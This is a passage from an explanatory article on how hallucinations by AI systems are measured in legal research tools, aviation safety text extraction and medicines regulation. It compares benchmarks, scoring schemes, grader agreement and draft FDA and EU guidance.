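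The researchers first coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then coded each correct answer as "grounded" if the authorities it cites support it, "misgrounded" if they don't, and "ungrounded" if it cites none. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. This scheme does little to penalise omissions, because a true answer to only part of the question still counts as correct.

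The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI had a similar hallucination rate to Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to most questions, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded. Refusing to answer lowers a rate per question, just as deleting text lowers a count of errors. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be wrong. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which answered from memory, hallucinated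 on 43% of the questions.

Three people with legal expertise graded the answers. A fourth then graded 48 of them using only the written criteria, and gave the same final label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) in 85.4% of cases (kappa 0.77). Agreement was better than in most of the medical studies, partly because all three labels were common. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 37%, compared with 92% in the earlier example with rare errors. With only 48 answers, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 73% to 93%. The study gives no separate figure for groundedness, which is probably harder to judge.

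### A real case cited for the wrong point

The best-known legal hallucinations are invented cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls the first famous example, from 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases ChatGPT had made up. Anyone who looks up such a case in a complete database will find that it doesn't exist.

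A misgrounded citation passes that lookup because the cited case is real. Magesh and colleagues illustrate their codes with the sentence "The right to same sex marriage is protected under the U.S. Constitution". The grounded version cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, while the misgrounded version cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Word overlap doesn't reliably expose the error either. With the grounded version as the reference, 14 of the 19 words in the misgrounded version match, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.74. The same sentence with no citation scores 0.77, so the metric barely distinguishes a missing citation from a misleading one.

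Comparing the answer with the cited opinion instead of a reference answer has a similar weakness. Westlaw's tool wrote that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, and cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. The opinion discusses collateral, property and what counts as returned, so its vocabulary closely matches that of the wrong answer.

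In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned that rule. A verifier that read only *Arturo D.* would find the rule there and accept the claim. Legal databases mark overruled cases, but Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool hid citations to such cases while keeping the statements based on them, which would have removed the evidence a reader needed to spot the error.

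Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. A corrector could repair some of the reasoning errors by rereading the retrieved documents, but it would have to search again to repair an answer based on the wrong documents.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes the stricter test of whether an authority supports a claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of a case. This is a better test than whether the citation exists, but it requires an evaluator who knows the law. Other researchers still confuse the two standards. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes the Stanford result as "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses", although that range also covers false statements and real cases cited for the wrong point.

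### Newer legal tools and a more lenient score

The Stanford rates are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates Lexis Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The newer products can still contribute to mistakes. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, though one brief can't show how often this happens.

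A later comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, collected answers in July 2025 from three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI. Law firms wrote 200 questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing where it came from, and a third checked any score of zero. The published method doesn't include a measure of agreement between the scorers.

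The evaluators gave separate marks for accuracy (50% of the total), quality of citations, which they called authoritativeness (40%), and suitability for sharing with a client (10%). The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and the lawyers scored 71%. For authoritativeness, the legal AI products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

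An accuracy of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right, because an answer could earn one, two or three points. The scoring is also lenient about the error that worried Magesh and colleagues. Suppose an answer is correct and well written, and cites one of the expected cases along with another that doesn't support it. It gets full marks for accuracy and presentation but one point out of three for authority:

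total = 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 73%

That is close to the products' average totals of 74% to 78%. The Stanford researchers would have coded the same answer as a hallucination.

The lawyers' lower score also needs caution, because they tended to write short answers and lost marks for omitting parts of the reference answer. On a question about the Federal Trade Commission's power over nonprofit organisations, they scored 18% because they gave the general rule without the exceptions. That omission may be serious, but it is different from stating the law incorrectly.

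The comparison can't update the Stanford rates because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. If companies can withdraw after testing, the published results may favour products that did well. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

### Can a program check legal citations?

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can recognise that a real citation doesn't support its claim, which is the step a legal corrector would need most. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered genuine citations from court opinions and briefs, replacing the cited case in some and changing only the page number in others. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. When a citation gave a page, they received the text of that page, so they didn't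 need to search for it.

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

These results are for court opinions. On briefs, the models caught 52% to 83% of wrong pages. Verma found that they tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, even if it didn't support the claim. Telling them explicitly to check the cited page helped but also produced more false alarms.

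If 60 of 1,000 citations had a wrong page, GPT-5.4 would catch about 36 of them and also flag 123 valid ones. A corrector acting on these flags could damage more than three valid citations for every wrong one it could repair.

Some of the missed errors may not be errors, since a court can discuss the same point over several pages. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the benchmark's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. All three labelled the same ten citations from briefs and agreed on eight. Gwet's AC1 was 0.85 but kappa was −0.07, an extreme example of how kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Ten citations are too few to make either figure reliable.

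*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) presents a broader test, based on mistakes in actual court filings. Its 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have one of five faults: the case doesn't exist, the name and reference belong to different cases, the page is wrong, the quotation is inexact, or the case doesn't support the claim. GPT-5, with tools to search legal databases, caught 84.4% of the faults and had an F1 of 55.0%, which together imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly three of every five flags were false alarms. It caught 83.2% of the cases that didn't support the claim but only 52.8% of the wrong pages.

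A few of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, because the program also found real mistakes in briefs written before language models were common. Other failures occurred because page numbers and some opinions are hard to obtain without a commercial subscription. A person without a lawyer has the same problem when checking a citation by hand.

### Aviation: small models and automatic scores

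Aviation researchers have mostly tested whether language models can turn written reports into structured data. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, November 2026) tested a very small open model on 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The model had to list concepts such as hazards, human factors and consequences, quote the evidence for them, and state which concepts contributed to or resulted in others.

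The researchers compared the output with a reference list of 3,763 concepts and 467 relations. Experts reviewed the matches between differently worded concepts, so "engine lost power" could match "loss of engine power". A relation counted only if both concepts, the type of relation and its direction were right. The best F1 score was 32% for concepts and 7% for relations, so the model found some of the elements of an accident but hardly ever identified what caused what.

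A program, rather than an expert, checked whether each quotation occurred word for word in the narrative. With the best prompt in the main comparison, 59% did. This check is useful for catching invented evidence, but Nanyonga and colleagues stress that a match doesn't show that the quotation supports the model's answer. If a narrative says that the pilot "reported no fuel problems", a model could quote "fuel problems" exactly and list a fuel problem as a hazard.

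A larger model, Qwen3-8B, reached 51% for concepts and 35% for relations, but on only 35 narratives, which the researchers took in processing order instead of at random. Both models are very small by current standards, so these scores don't show what leading models can do. Nanyonga and colleagues also cite a different system whose relations were 98% to 100% accurate on 50 reports, but that test measured only precision, not recall.

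The evidence for a more ambitious system is weaker. Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in the Skies*, converted 68,681 US accident records into a knowledge graph that a language model could query. They assessed whether the graph reflected the structure of the records, whether the model wrote valid database queries, and whether its answers came only from the retrieved data. Their description of these assessments doesn't mention aviation experts as judges. The system could pass the last two assessments even if the query didn't match the user's question or the answer didn't address it.

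The graph has 205,922 entities and 137,241 relationships, almost exactly three entities and two relationships per record. Linking each accident to an aircraft and each aircraft to a manufacturer would give the same ratio. Such a graph can be used to check whether an accident involved a Boeing 737, but those links alone can't be used to check why it happened. The abstract's claims of "improved accuracy" and reduced hallucination therefore need to be tested on questions about causes, with answers that experts have checked.

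Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, used similarity scores for a task with no single right answer. Their system invents hazard scenarios for analysts to consider. To measure realism, they compared each scenario with the most similar real report, using Jaccard similarity for factors such as weather and flight phase:

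Jaccard similarity = factors in both / factors in either

If two descriptions with 13 factors each differ in one, they share 12 of 14 distinct factors and score 0.86. The score is the same whichever factor differs, so a wrong light condition lowers it as much as a wrong failed component. Scenarios close to past accidents also score higher, although analysts want some that nobody has thought of. Mascia and colleagues present the output as support for analysts and say that experts must review it.

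### What medicines regulators ask for

Regulators decide whether a company's evidence is good enough for a particular use. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft excludes uses such as writing a submission, if they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A program that only improved the style of a submission would probably be excluded, but one that changed descriptions of side effects might not be.

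The FDA's framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will inform the decision.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
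6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model would identify low-risk patients who could go home instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. If the model alone determines who goes home, its influence is high and a mistake could be fatal, so the company needs strong evidence. If the evidence falls short, the company can collect more, add safeguards, or give the model less influence.

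The draft calls for test data that are independent of the development data and relevant to the intended use. Its example metrics include sensitivity, precision and F1. It also calls for confidence intervals but sets no general pass mark. Where a person works with the model, the company should evaluate the two together. The studies of doctors who overlooked AI errors support this.

The European Commission's draft Annex 22, published for consultation in July 2025, is stricter and covers a narrower area, the manufacture of medicines. For critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it allows only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for these uses. In less critical uses, qualified staff must take responsibility for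 the output. The draft would therefore rule out a language model that corrected critical manufacturing records by itself, regardless of its test scores.

For the models it allows, the draft requires experts in the process to define the intended use and approve acceptance criteria before testing. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. The test data must cover the full range of expected inputs, stay separate from the training data, and have labels that the manufacturer has verified, for example through several independent experts. The draft discourages test data made by generative AI, so a benchmark with errors planted by a language model, such as the CT benchmark for radiology metrics, would need special justification. The draft's example metrics, which include sensitivity, specificity and F1, suit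 a model that accepts or rejects a product.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has used a regulatory sandbox called AI Airlock to study these problems with real products. The pilot included a Philips tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and an AutoMedica tool that answers questions from clinical guidelines. Hallucination is a risk for both. The sandbox helps companies and the regulator work out what evidence such products need, but taking part does not confer approval, and there is no pass mark.

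Neither draft names a metric for hallucinations in free text. Both were issued for comment, so a company has to check these details against any final version.

### Sources, judges and the worst error

| | Law | Aviation | Medicines regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers must agree with | Statutes and court opinions that apply in that place and on that date | Accident and incident reports, regulations | Independent test data with verified labels |
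| Who judges | Lawyers and law librarians in studies; courts in practice | Experts in the SmolLM2 study; mostly programs in the others | Process experts and company staff, then the regulator |
| A particularly dangerous error | A real authority cited for something it doesn't support | A wrong cause or an invented procedure | A mistake that reaches a patient or a batch of medicine |

Responsibility is most personal in law, where a lawyer signs the filing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. An error rate can't be calculated from the tracker, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

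The same edit can also matter in one field and not in another. Liu and colleagues made one misquotation by changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The meaning is the same, and the altered quotation has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.80. Such a change would usually be harmless in a patient's record, but inside quotation marks in a legal brief it attributes to a court words it never wrote. The right test for quotations is an exact comparison with the source, which a simple program can do.
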